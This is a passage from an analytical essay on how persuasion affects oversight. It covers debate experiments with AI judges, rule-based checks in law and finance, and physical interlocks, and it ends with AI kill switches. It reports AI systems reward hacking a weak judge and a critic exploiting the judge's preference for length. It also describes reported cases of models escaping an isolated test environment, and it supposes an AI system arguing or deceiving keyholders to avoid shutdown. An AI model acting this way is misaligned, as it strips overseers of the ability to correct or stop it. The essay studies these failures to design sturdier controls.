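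The resulting shift of 8.6 percentage points towards the favoured side (95 percent interval 2.9 to 14.2) multiplies that side's odds of winning by about 1.4, compared with roughly 3 for a side that had the only lawyer in the New Jersey pay arbitrations. The four styles had similar estimated effects, between 7 and 11 points, but the study was too small to establish the effect of any one style.

The researchers first tested the rewritten arguments on six AI judges. They kept a version only if it moved at least one judge towards the favoured side and moved none away. Otherwise, they generated a new one. The 8.6 points therefore reflect the effect of arguments that had already been tested, and an untested rewrite would probably have a smaller effect. But a company could test its arguments the same way before sending them to a regulator, so the selected arguments may be more realistic.

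Other features of the experiment could have made the effect larger than it would be in a real debate. The opponent's messages did not change after the rewriting, so the opponent could not point out a new fallacy or explain new jargon. The stories were also hard, and participants identified the culprit only about half the time. As in mock trials, an advocate has the most influence when the evidence leaves people unsure.

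Recognising the manipulation may offer some protection. Among the 30 percent of participants who correctly identified the favoured side, 48 percent had chosen that side, compared with 63 percent of the others. However, the researchers asked about bias only after participants had chosen a culprit, so some may have called a side biased because they already disagreed with it.

Speaking order may have mattered even more. Participants were right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. But the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the 22-point gap may mean only that the stories in which it spoke first were easier. A fairer test would present every story in both orders.

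Participants who cited physical evidence for their choice were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who cited other considerations, such as motive. This doesn't prove that telling people to look for physical evidence would help, since better detectives may do it anyway. The instruction would be easy to test, and it would make the decision depend more on facts that an advocate cannot rephrase.

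### People, AI systems and panels as judges

Debate can correct people's mistakes when the sides are equally matched. Carro and colleagues tested this with 507 people, using debates between two copies of the AI system Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known science and technology. Each copy wrote three messages of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the participants began with a mistaken general belief about the topic, such as the belief that supersonic airliners had never existed.

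| Arrangement | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then discussion among several people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Single judges improved after debate by an amount unlikely to be due to chance, and did not improve after consultancy. But the debate group started below 50 percent, so even guessing at random would have raised its score. Its final score was only about 9 points higher than the consultancy group's, and with roughly 100 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

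Voting was more accurate than a single judge. The researchers calculated the votes afterwards from judgements that people had made separately. Weighting the votes by confidence helped because confident people were right more often. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61 percent of all judgements after the debate were correct, compared with 75 percent of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Discussion did not improve accuracy, since participants were already right 63.0 percent of the time after reading the debate and before discussing it.

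This advantage may depend on the debaters being equally strong. In the same study, consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate, as online research did for Recchia and colleagues' freelancers. If a much stronger advocate can make people confident in a false answer, weighting votes by confidence will give more influence to the people it has fooled. An overseer could test for this by repeating the experiment with a strong debater on the wrong side and a weak one on the right side.

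AI judges that were weaker than the debaters gained less than people did. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but most of the other AI judges showed no reliable improvement. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. The stronger AI judges already knew most of the answers, so they had little room to improve. When the researchers instructed AI judges to start from mistaken beliefs, results varied between systems, and some judges held those beliefs more firmly after the debate.

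A panel of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent accuracy when the judges had to discuss each case until they agreed. In panels of three copies, a lone judge that was right gave in about 26 percent of the time, while a lone judge that was wrong switched to the correct answer about 18 percent of the time. Panels of different AI systems showed the opposite pattern. A panel that must talk until it agrees loses the protection that launch controllers get from each having a veto.

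### When a critic helps

An opponent is useful only if it knows something the judge doesn't and the judge can use that knowledge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this with programming and logic problems whose answers a computer can check. One AI system proposed a solution, a critic said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker system decided whether the solution was correct. The critic could agree with the solution, whereas critics in most earlier debates had to oppose it.

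The experiment covered five combinations of debating system and judge. In three, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with consultancy, on a measure that gives equal weight to spotting correct and incorrect solutions. In the other two, it made no difference. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, and the three in which the critic helped also used the most capable systems, so broader ability may explain part of the difference.

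In the successful combinations, the judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer incorrect solutions without rejecting many more correct ones. A regulator needs this kind of improvement when approving an unsafe system does far more harm than refusing a safe one. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable. A regulator might therefore get more from one independent review with objections its staff can test than from a long exchange of briefs. But while staff can run a program to see whether it fails on a certain input, they have no similar test for whether a risk is "acceptable".

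Debate also depends on how far the debaters' ability exceeds the judge's. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures this gap with Elo ratings, the chess ranking system, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one in a direct contest. It models a chain in which each AI system helps to oversee a somewhat stronger one. It estimates that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7 percent of the time when the strongest system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, and less often with stronger systems. The 51.7 percent figure is little better than the roughly 50 percent a judge would get by guessing between two answers.

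On the main set of questions, more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. This suggests improving the judge is worthwhile. But both debaters became more capable together, so the result does not show that a judge could resist a debater far more capable than its opponent.

An AI system trained to convince a judge may learn to do so without improving its answers, a problem researchers call reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a test on mathematics problems in which a weaker AI judge, which did not learn during the experiment, decided the rewards. When a system trained alone, the judge's approval kept rising after the share of correct answers had begun to fall. When it trained against a critic, accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7 percent compared with 72.6, and stayed there much longer. Training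 on the true answers reached 77.3 percent, so adding the critic closed a little under half of the gap between that result and training alone.

The critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, its messages grew much longer and it won almost every exchange because the judge preferred longer messages. This happened even though the same AI system played both sides, so they were equally able. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance, but they also prevented the critic from giving longer explanations of its objections that might have helped the judge.

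## The record of bright-line rules and automatic triggers

An advocate has less influence over the outcome under a fixed rule than before a judge who likes long messages. How long the rule limits that influence depends on who decides whether someone has broken it and who can change it. American antitrust law offers a record of both approaches, because courts have applied bright-line rules to some agreements and an open standard to others for over a century.

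### Agreements that no excuse can save

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Taken literally, that would cover almost every business contract, since a café that agrees to buy all its coffee from one roaster can't buy it from another. Courts therefore read the Act as a ban on unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But a few kinds of agreement are illegal *per se*. If two rival bakeries agree on the price of bread, proof of the agreement is enough to establish a violation, and the court won't hear evidence that the price was fair. The Congressional Research Service's *Resale Price Maintenance No Longer a Per Se Antitrust Offense* describes such an offence as automatic and "not capable of being justified".

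Carrier (2009), in *The Rule of Reason*, found that defendants won 221 of the 222 federal cases between 1999 and 2009 in which a court reached a final judgment under the rule of reason. The exception concerned a rule by which Visa and MasterCard barred their member banks from issuing American Express or Discover cards.

Most of these defendants did not need to justify their agreements. In 215 of the cases, the plaintiff lost at the first stage by failing to show that the agreement harmed competition, and judges weighed harms against benefits in only five. A plaintiff can show harm through an actual effect, such as a higher price, or by proving that the defendant has market power. Whether a defendant has market power depends on how broadly the court defines the market. A maker of leather sandals has no power in the market for shoes but may have a lot in the market for handmade leather sandals.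 In 98 of the 215 cases, the court found that the defendant lacked market power.

The first stage seems to have become harder to pass. Carrier (1999), in *The Real Rule of Reason*, found that 84 percent of 495 cases from 1977 to 1999 ended there, compared with 97 percent in the later count. Carrier and Lemley (2025), in *Rule or Reason?*, extend the count to 2021 and report that judges did any weighing in only one of the 180 most recent cases.

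These figures do not measure argument sensitivity. If defendants won however well the plaintiffs argued, the burden of proof would be deciding most cases, and the rule of reason would be nearly argument-insensitive. The figures also leave out settlements, and a plaintiff whose case survives the early motions is in a good position to get one. If 200 other plaintiffs had settled for money, for example, plaintiffs would have got something in 201 of 422 cases, or 48 percent. Carrier also left out unreported jury verdicts.

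We also cannot compare the 221 defence victories with results under per se rules, because the cases involve different conduct. Rivals who fix prices nearly always hurt their customers, while a manufacturer that gives one shop an exclusive territory may not. Plaintiffs should lose more of the second kind of case even if advocacy has no effect.

One dispute went through both systems. Leegin, a maker of leather goods, refused to supply shops that sold its products below its suggested prices, and one shop, Kay's Kloset, sued. Agreements between a manufacturer and its retailers on minimum prices had been illegal per se since 1911, so the trial judge excluded Leegin's expert testimony about the benefits of its policy, according to the summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Leegin Creative Leather Products, Inc. v. PSKS, Inc.* (2007). The jury found for the shop, and the judgment came to nearly $4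 million after the court tripled the damages, as the law requires.

Leegin could not defend its policy under the rule, so it attacked the rule. It argued that minimum prices can help competition, for example by letting a shop spend money on good service without losing customers to a discounter. Respected economists agreed, and the Supreme Court noted that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission also wanted the change. In 2007, the Court overturned the 1911 precedent by five votes to four. The shop had to start again under the rule of reason, and in 2010 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of its case because the shop had not described a plausible market. The shop had changed some of its legal claims by then, but the case concerned the same dealings with Leegin that had won it the $4 million judgment.

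### Narrowing a rule without repealing it

The Court had already removed several other agreements from the per se category, including, in 1977, a manufacturer's limits on where its dealers may sell and, in 1997, maximum resale prices. Each change supported the next, and in Leegin the Court pointed to the earlier ones, which made the per se rule on minimum prices look like a holdover.

Carrier and Lemley also describe a less visible kind of erosion. Courts decline to apply a per se rule when the conduct takes a slightly new form or occurs in a new industry, even if it easily fits the existing category. (Lemley represented the plaintiffs in the case they cite as an example.) Two competitors who want to set a price together can therefore present their arrangement as a joint venture, and their lawyers will argue about what it is instead of whether price-fixing is acceptable. The rule remains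 in force, but fewer and fewer cases fall under it.

Some of this erosion probably improved the law. Carrier and Lemley accept that many agreements between manufacturers and sellers deserve a closer look, though they attribute the rest of the erosion to an ideological belief that antitrust enforcement does more harm than good. The per se category had also grown in its early decades, partly because companies kept inventing new ways to restrain trade. A plain agreement between rivals to fix prices is still illegal per se, and an advocate who wants to change that has to persuade Congress or a majority of the Supreme Court.

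### Banks that run short of capital

Bank supervisors in the 1980s often let failing savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover. Many got worse, and the clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. In 1991, Congress responded with prompt corrective action, which ties what supervisors must do to how much capital a bank has.

| Capital level | What follows |
|---|---|
| Below 8% of risk-weighted assets | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital and limit its growth |
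| Below 6% of risk-weighted assets | The supervisor must also impose stronger measures, such as making the bank raise money or replace its managers |
| Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | The supervisor must close the bank or take control of it within 90 days |

Supervisors can override the last step if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) agrees that another course would better protect the deposit insurance fund, but they must justify that choice again every 90 days.

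The 2 percent line should let the FDIC close a bank while it can still repay its depositors. In 2011, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that every bank that had gone through this process for lack of capital since 2008 and then failed had cost the insurance fund money.

The problem was that reported capital falls only after a bank admits its losses. A bank that reports $1 billion of assets and owes depositors $980 million is exactly at the 2 percent line. If those assets are really worth 10 percent less than reported, the bank is already $80 million short when the trigger applies. The GAO found that other signs, such as heavy lending to a single sector, gave earlier warning, and recommended a further trigger based on unsafe practices.

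A bank can also argue about the measurement instead of the threshold. In May 2008, the Californian lender IndyMac received $18 million from its parent company. Its supervisor let it count the money as if it had arrived by the end of March, which kept its capital ratio for that quarter above the 10 percent it needed to be classed as "well capitalised". Without that label, IndyMac would have needed the FDIC's permission to keep taking deposits through brokers. IndyMac failed that July, which cost the deposit insurance fund more than $10 billion.

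Silicon Valley Bank was further from the trigger when it failed in March 2023. It had reported itself well capitalised at the end of 2022, with equity of about $16 billion. But it also held bonds worth about $15 billion less on the market than in its accounts, because accounting rules let a bank ignore price changes in bonds it plans to hold to maturity. Subtracting that loss, and ignoring taxes, would have left about $1 billion of equity against $209 billion of assets, or 0.5 percent, far below the 2 percent line. Depositors withdrew $42 billion on March 9, and California's regulator closed the bank the next day.

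Supervisors with discretion did no better. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them. The trigger that would have required them to act depended on figures that left out the losses. In 2024, the GAO suggested that Congress require triggers based on something other than capital.

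The rescue of the bank's depositors set aside another fixed rule from the 1991 law, which requires the FDIC to resolve a failed bank at the lowest cost. Following that rule would normally have left uninsured depositors with losses. An exception for threats to the whole financial system requires approval from two thirds of the FDIC's board, two thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and the Treasury Secretary, who must consult the president. They all agreed within a weekend. Separate approvals, like those required of launch controllers, may not stop an action if the same argument persuades everyone.

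The capital rules may still have helped before any bank got into trouble. Aggarwal and Jacques (2001) found that American banks raised their capital ratios in response to prompt corrective action, apparently without taking more risk to compensate. A study of failed banks alone would miss that benefit.

### Sixty days of war

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973 over President Nixon's veto. It requires a president who sends forces into "hostilities", or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent, to report to Congress within 48 hours. The president must then stop using those forces within 60 days unless Congress approves, but can take up to 30 more days to withdraw them safely. The 60-day limit is clear, but the Resolution does not define "hostilities", and the president's own lawyers decide first whether the limit applies.

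In 2011, the United States was still bombing targets in Libya when the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit ran out. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told Congress that the bombing did not amount to "hostilities" because the mission, the danger to American forces, the risk of escalation and the military means were all limited. *Trump's Interpretation of the War Powers Resolution Is Wrong But Not Crazy*, an article in the presidential-power newsletter Executive Functions, adds that Koh called "hostilities" an ambiguous standard. The New York Times reported at the time that the Pentagon's general counsel and the acting head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had disagreed with his reading. Because his lawyers disagreed, President Obama could choose whose advice to follow, and he took the advice that let the bombing continue.

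Presidents have also restarted the clock by treating one conflict as many. During clashes with Iran in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988, the Reagan administration reported each encounter separately and often described it as closed. The Obama administration filed separate letters for nearly every round of its early strikes on the Islamic State. *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* (Anderson 2026) describes how President Biden used the same approach for strikes on militias in Iraq and Syria. If every pause resets the count, a president could repeatedly fight for 55 days and stop for 10, which would allow about 309 days of fighting a year without reaching the deadline.

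President Trump stretched this argument further in 2026. American strikes on Iran began on February 28, and he reported them to Congress on March 2, which set a deadline of May 1. Some Republican lawmakers were working on an authorisation for the war, according to CBS News' *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"*. On May 1, Trump wrote to Congress that there had been no exchange of fire since a ceasefire on April 7 and that the hostilities had therefore "terminated".

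The argument has some support in precedent. A real ceasefire can end a conflict, and if the bombing of Libya did not count as hostilities, a lull in the fighting with Iran might not either. But the United States had been blockading Iran's ports since April 13, and on April 19 its navy had fired on an Iranian ship to disable its engine. Anderson and Executive Functions both stress that the clock also covers situations where hostilities are imminent, and a blockade under constant threat of renewed fighting seems to qualify. An analysis in Just Security (2026) argues that American operations counted as hostilities even under the administration's own narrow definition. The administration also had not filed the separate reports that earlier presidents used to support their claims of separate conflicts.

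These objections may be right, but the critics had no court that would rule on them. Courts have dismissed earlier suits over the 60-day limit without deciding whether the president broke it, usually because they considered the dispute political or found that the plaintiffs had no right to sue. Anderson thinks a case brought by service members might get further, especially because a 2012 Supreme Court decision narrowed the grounds for calling a dispute political.

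In June 2026, the Senate voted 50 to 48 for a House-passed resolution directing the president to withdraw from the conflict with Iran. It was the first such measure to pass both chambers, according to CBS News' *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump* (2026). But it was a concurrent resolution, which lacks the force of law, as The Week's *Trump vs Congress* (2026) explains. In July, Trump told Congress that hostilities had resumed on July 7, which opened a new 60-day window, according to The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (2026).

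In November, the Senate rejected another attempt to limit strikes (CBS News, *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*, 2026). Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Anderson (*Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, 2026) saw no direct way to end the conflict, even after the Democrats' large victory in the midterm elections.

The reinterpretation reversed what happens when Congress does nothing. The clock was supposed to end an unauthorised war unless majorities in both chambers voted for it. If the president's reading prevails, the war continues unless Congress passes a binding law against it, which takes two thirds of each chamber if the president vetoes it. That means up to 67 votes in the Senate, where the June resolution got 50.

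The limit still has some influence. In 1983, after hostile fire killed American marines in Lebanon, Congress passed a law stating that the clock had started and allowing the mission 18 more months. Executive Functions notes that the Resolution's procedures forced repeated votes on Iran in 2026, and that these votes became harder for some Republicans as the war grew unpopular. The administration still claimed that it had complied, although Trump had called the limit unconstitutional. So the clock made the war politically harder to continue, but it did not work as an automatic trigger.

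### A ban that courts would not soften

The Delaney Clause of 1958 left officials much less room for interpretation. It bars the FDA from approving any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals when they eat it, however small the dose. Congress added a similar clause for colourings in 1960.

In the 1980s, the FDA tried to make an exception for trivial risks so that it could allow two dyes in cosmetics, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19. It estimated a user's lifetime risk of cancer at no more than 1 in 19 billion for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red. If all 240 million Americans then alive had used the orange dye, there would have been about a 1 percent chance of a single extra case. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court agreed that the risks were trivial but still ruled against the FDA, because Congress had left no room for an exception. The check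 held even though the court accepted the agency's argument about the risks.

Other attempts to avoid the clause changed what it covered. The dye Green No. 5 contained traces of a cancer-causing impurity, but tests did not show that the dye as a whole caused cancer. The FDA argued that the clause applied only to the additive as a whole, and an appeals court accepted this in 1984.

Companies and consumers who wanted a real exception had to go to Congress. In 1977, the FDA proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin after it caused bladder tumours in rats. Saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, and the public objected loudly. Congress suspended the ban and repeatedly extended the suspension. Later research suggested that the tumours came from a process that does not occur in people, so the override probably corrected a mistake.

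Something similar happened with pesticides. In 1992, an appeals court ruled that the EPA could not ignore trivial cancer risks from residues in processed food. Four years later, Congress exempted pesticide residues from the clause and set a new test, "a reasonable certainty of no harm". This replaced a bright-line rule with a standard, and much of the argument is now about how to estimate the risk.

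The FDA could also leave the clause unenforced. In 1990, it ended the use of Red No. 3 in cosmetics because the dye had caused thyroid tumours in male rats. It said it planned to do the same for food, but left the dye in sweets and cherries for 35 years. Consumer groups petitioned the agency in 2022, and in January 2025 it revoked the approval, giving food companies two years to comply. The FDA said that the dye does not cause cancer in people in the way it does in male rats, but that the law required it to act anyway. It had still been able to put off the decision, and during those years companies could sell the dye without having to win an argument about its safety.

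### Markets that stop themselves

An automatic trading halt removes this opportunity for delay because nobody has to decide that the market is panicking. American exchanges introduced market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rule, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7 percent below the previous day's close. It stops for another 15 minutes at 13 percent and for the rest of the day at 20 percent.

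The 7 percent halt took effect on four days in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. On March 9, it came about four minutes after trading opened. A fund manager with an excellent argument that prices needed to fall further would have had no official to persuade before trading stopped. The Securities and Exchange Commission could have suspended the rule by emergency order but did not.

In 2021, a working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to calm the market. But its members were partly judging their own rule, and nobody can observe how those four days would have gone without it, so we can be more confident that the halts followed the rule than that they helped.

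People had argued about the thresholds beforehand. The exchanges first set them in points on the Dow Jones index, and 250 points was about 12 percent of the index in 1988. By October 1997, they had raised the first threshold to 350 points and a second to 550, but the index had grown so much that these were only about 4.5 and 7 percent. On October 27, the first threshold triggered a 30-minute pause and the second closed the market early, after a percentage fall that would not have stopped trading at all in 1988. The exchanges switched to percentages the next year. In May 2010, prices plunged and recovered within minutes without reaching the 10 percent threshold then in force, so the exchanges later lowered it to 7. These changes came too late to help traders who were losing money on the days that prompted them.

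China introduced its own version in January 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies fell 5 percent, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7 percent. Both halts took effect on January 4, the system's first day, and again on January 7, when the whole session lasted less than half an hour. The regulator suspended the system that evening, after four trading days.

The narrow gap between the two thresholds was probably part of the problem. After a first halt at 5 percent, a further fall of only 2 points would end trading for the day, so anyone who might need cash had a reason to sell as soon as trading resumed. The gap in the American rule is 6 points. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Hui Chen and three colleagues, 2024) shows in a theoretical model that halts can lower prices and make them more volatile as the market nears a threshold. China's halts worked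 as written, but they may have caused some of the falls that triggered them.

### What went with holding

A rule holds if the stated consequence follows from the stated fact, even if the rule is unwise. The table compares the rules by whether they hold in this sense.

| Rule | Who establishes the fact | Must anyone act on it? | Who can set the rule aside | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on minimum resale prices | Court | Yes, a court | Supreme Court or Congress | Lasted 96 years, though Congress let states permit such agreements for nearly four decades |
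| Bank capital triggers | Bank, with checks by its supervisor | Yes, the supervisor | Supervisor with the FDIC | Often came too late |
| War Powers clock | President's lawyers | Yes, the president | In practice, the president's lawyers | Presidents repeatedly reinterpreted it |
| Delaney Clause | FDA | Yes, the FDA | Congress | Courts refused an exception, but the FDA delayed |
| American trading halts | Published index | No | Exchanges with their regulator | Worked on all four days in 2020 |
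| Chinese trading halts | Published index | No | Regulator | Worked on both days, then the regulator suspended them |

Automatic execution seems to protect a rule when someone wants to break it. Nobody evaded either country's trading halts, whereas officials could postpone the ban on Red No. 3 or let IndyMac count its money early. But automatic execution did not make the Chinese rule last, because the regulator could suspend it overnight. The Delaney Clause and the ban on minimum resale prices needed courts and officials to apply them, yet both survived for decades, probably because their opponents had to persuade Congress or the Supreme Court to change them.

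Who reports the fact that triggers a rule may matter more than how easy the fact is to check. A number of days is as easy to check as a percentage fall in an index, but the president's lawyers decide whether the 60 days have started. Similarly, a bank puts the first value on its own loans. A trader who wants to avoid a trading halt, however, can't choose the figure for the S&P 500.

Six rules are too few to show which of these features mattered. The rules also differ in how much anyone stood to gain by breaking them. A trader can usually tolerate a 15-minute pause, but a president who believes a war is necessary will look hard for a way to continue it. A two-month trading halt would face far more pressure, and its operators might decide that they had discretion to end it early.

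A distant override also makes a bad rule slower to suspend. China's regulator could end its trading halts the same evening because it did not need anyone else's consent. If the national legislature alone could have suspended them, traders might have faced the same rush to sell for weeks.

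## The record of physical controls

A rule works only if a person or machine carries it out. A physical control blocks the act itself, so persuading someone helps only if that person can remove the control.

Most records of physical controls describe accidents that involved no skilled advocate. They are still relevant because an advocate who wants a barrier removed tries to convince the person who holds the key that removing it is safe, and in some accidents that person already believed this for other reasons.

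### The interlocks missing from the Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer. It could send a weak electron beam into the patient or turn a much stronger one into X-rays, and a turntable had to put the right equipment in the beam's path. Two earlier models, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, used software mainly for convenience. Computing Cases' *System Safety* explains that the Therac-25's designers removed many of the hardware interlocks and left safety almost entirely to the software. An interlock blocks an action until some condition is met, as when a microwave oven won't run with its door open. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 massively overdosed six people.

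The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had an impressive safety argument. After the second overdose, it blamed a small switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault. It modified the machine and claimed it was now 100,000 times safer. Four more overdoses followed. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) points out that the first safety analysis had left out the software.

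By early 1987, AECL was offering the FDA software corrections that the agency could not fully check. FDA staff wrote in an internal memo that it was impossible to find every way the software might fail. An AECL manager told hospitals that two outside experts had reviewed the software, but he could not name them. The FDA declared the machine defective and demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL also added a circuit that stops the beam after a single pulse if it detects too much radiation.

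With these barriers in place, the FDA no longer had to decide whether the software was free of errors. It still had to check the barriers, and it found that AECL's description of the interlock circuit reversed the high and low signals. But checking the barriers was a much smaller task, and Leveson and Turner note that hardware usually fails in fewer ways than software does.

A physicist at the University of Chicago found that the Therac-20 contained one of the same software errors as the Therac-25. In the Therac-20, the error led to blown fuses instead of overdoses, because separate protective circuits kept the beam off.

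### Emergency pumps within the operators' reach

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators turned down a safety system that had started correctly. On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open and the reactor began losing cooling water. About two minutes later, emergency pumps started automatically and added around 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators saw the water level rising in one part of the system, thought the whole system was overfilling, and cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. Much of the reactor core was no longer covered by water and was severely damaged. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the damage would not have happened if the pumps had been left alone, even with the valve stuck open.

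Nobody persuaded the operators to do this. They had been trained to keep the water at a certain level, and the Kemeny Commission accepted that they had made an error but did not consider it the fundamental cause of the accident. The protection the pumps provided depended on what a few people in one room believed, and those people could act on a mistaken belief at once.

Taking the controls away from operators would be risky too, since an automatic system can start when it shouldn't. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission compromised by telling operators of similar plants to keep the pumps running until, among other conditions, the cooling water was at least 50°F below its boiling point. Operators could still turn down the pumps, but doing so now depended on a measurement.

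### A code that the crew did not have

The American military uses coded locks and a two-person rule to prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authority. The locks, called permissive action links, were first used on weapons stationed with allies in Europe. President Kennedy stopped sending weapons there until plans for locks were under way. Officials worried about "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" and "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One", according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) then committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those held by American forces.

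The Joint Chiefs of Staff had objected that no single device could improve both safety and readiness. Military leaders accepted the locks partly because they could station locked weapons more widely. But during a conflict between Greece and Turkey in 1974, the defence secretary learned that many of the smaller weapons still had no locks. Fitting them took about two more years, so the presidential order that had settled the argument over whether to have locks took 14 years to carry out fully.

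Minuteman missiles, which are based in silos in the United States, were locked with a code. Blair (2015), a former launch officer, says that until 1977 the code was eight zeros, already set on a panel in front of the crew. The Air Force told Congress that it had never used such a code, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). But Blair also quotes a declassified Air Force history that describes a plan to remove the launch code from the control centres to end their "independent launch capability". Whatever the digits were, the crew had the code, so the lock did little to restrain them, though it may have stopped an intruder.

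The Air Force made the change because it wanted to let one of the two crew members sleep on duty. The two-person rule requires two qualified people to watch each other whenever they are near a weapon or its controls, which they can't do if one is asleep. Blair says that crews had been sleeping on duty for years and that their superiors ignored it. Under the new system, the crew received the code only as part of a launch order, so someone who persuaded both officers to fire would still have needed the code from higher command.

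The drawback is that the missiles depend on a message getting through. Submarines are harder to communicate with, and for many years American submarines relied on procedures involving several keys and much of the crew instead of a code sent from outside.

### Successes that nobody writes down

Accident reports can establish the order of events and which barrier was missing, and engineers can often work out what would have prevented the harm. But the reports cannot show how often a type of barrier works. If an interlock blocks 99 dangerous faults and misses one, investigators may write a long report on the failure and never hear about the 99 successes. The blown fuses on the Therac-20 looked like a nuisance until the Therac-25 accidents gave people a reason to examine them.

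A clean record can make an untested barrier look as good as one that works. Hospitals had used Therac-25 machines for thousands of hours without accident, because the software errors appeared only when an operator acted within a very short interval.

Secrecy makes the nuclear record hard to judge. Blair cites a list of nearly 1,500 incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons from 2009 to 2013, including equipment failures and deliberate breaches of safety rules, which became public only after a freedom of information request. Even the Therac-25 record has gaps. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so little information is available about how the company developed the software. These cases are good evidence of how controls fail, but they can't show whether an interlock prevents half of all accidents or nearly all of them.

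### Permission to run or an order to stop

Many proposed controls on AI are off-switches, which leave the system running until someone decides to stop it. Locks have the opposite default, so a locked missile stays locked until someone decides to release it. An AI system arguing for its own survival would therefore have to persuade the keyholders of a lock, but it only has to keep the people who control an off-switch undecided.

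The number of people who must agree matters for the same reason. Suppose there are five keyholders, and a dangerous AI system has a 50 percent chance of persuading each one that it should keep running.

| Rule for the five keyholders | How many the system must persuade | Chance it keeps running if they judge independently | Chance if one argument persuades all or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five must agree to stop it | 1 | 97% | 50% |
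| Three must agree to stop it | 3 | 50% | 50% |
| Any one can stop it | 5 | 3% | 50% |

Requiring five signatures for a shutdown would make the system harder to stop. Letting any one keyholder stop it would lead to more mistaken shutdowns. If each of five keyholders wrongly stopped a safe system on 1 percent of occasions, together they would do so on about 5 percent.

The last column shows why the keyholders should also be hard for the system to reach. Five people who read the same AI-written briefing may all make the same mistake, while someone who never talks to the system and has separate instruments may notice it. A sensible design would make it quick to stop a dangerous system, since delay helps the system. It would make restarting the system or removing a barrier slow, so that critics have time to answer the argument for doing so.

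A switch can work more like a lock if a chip needs continuing permission to run. *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026) describes a suggestion by Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, that each data-centre chip should stop unless it receives an authorised message every minute. The AI system's advocates would then have to keep persuading whoever sends the message.

### What exists for AI in 2026

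Simple local controls already exist. Michael Vermeer of RAND, a research organisation, told Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial" because someone can unplug a cable. He thought stopping a system worldwide would be almost impossible.

Network isolation has a poor recent record. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had reached the internet from a "highly isolated" test environment. The company improved its security, but in September it had a second escape and paused training again, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (Forkast, 2026) reports that monitoring flagged the second breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed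 and the model ran for another two and a half hours. As with the Therac-25, a safety function did not work when it was needed; the delay did not come from a debate among officials.

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut a data centre's electricity quickly. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would probably have to go to court, where the decision would again depend on argument. Backup generators and batteries can also keep data centres running without the grid, as happened in two recent events. Colgan and colleagues also warn that a capable AI system could persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise order a shutdown. They find that current proposals mostly address who should decide, as with a July 2026 bill that would let the Department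 of Homeland Security order a shutdown, and say too little about how to carry one out.

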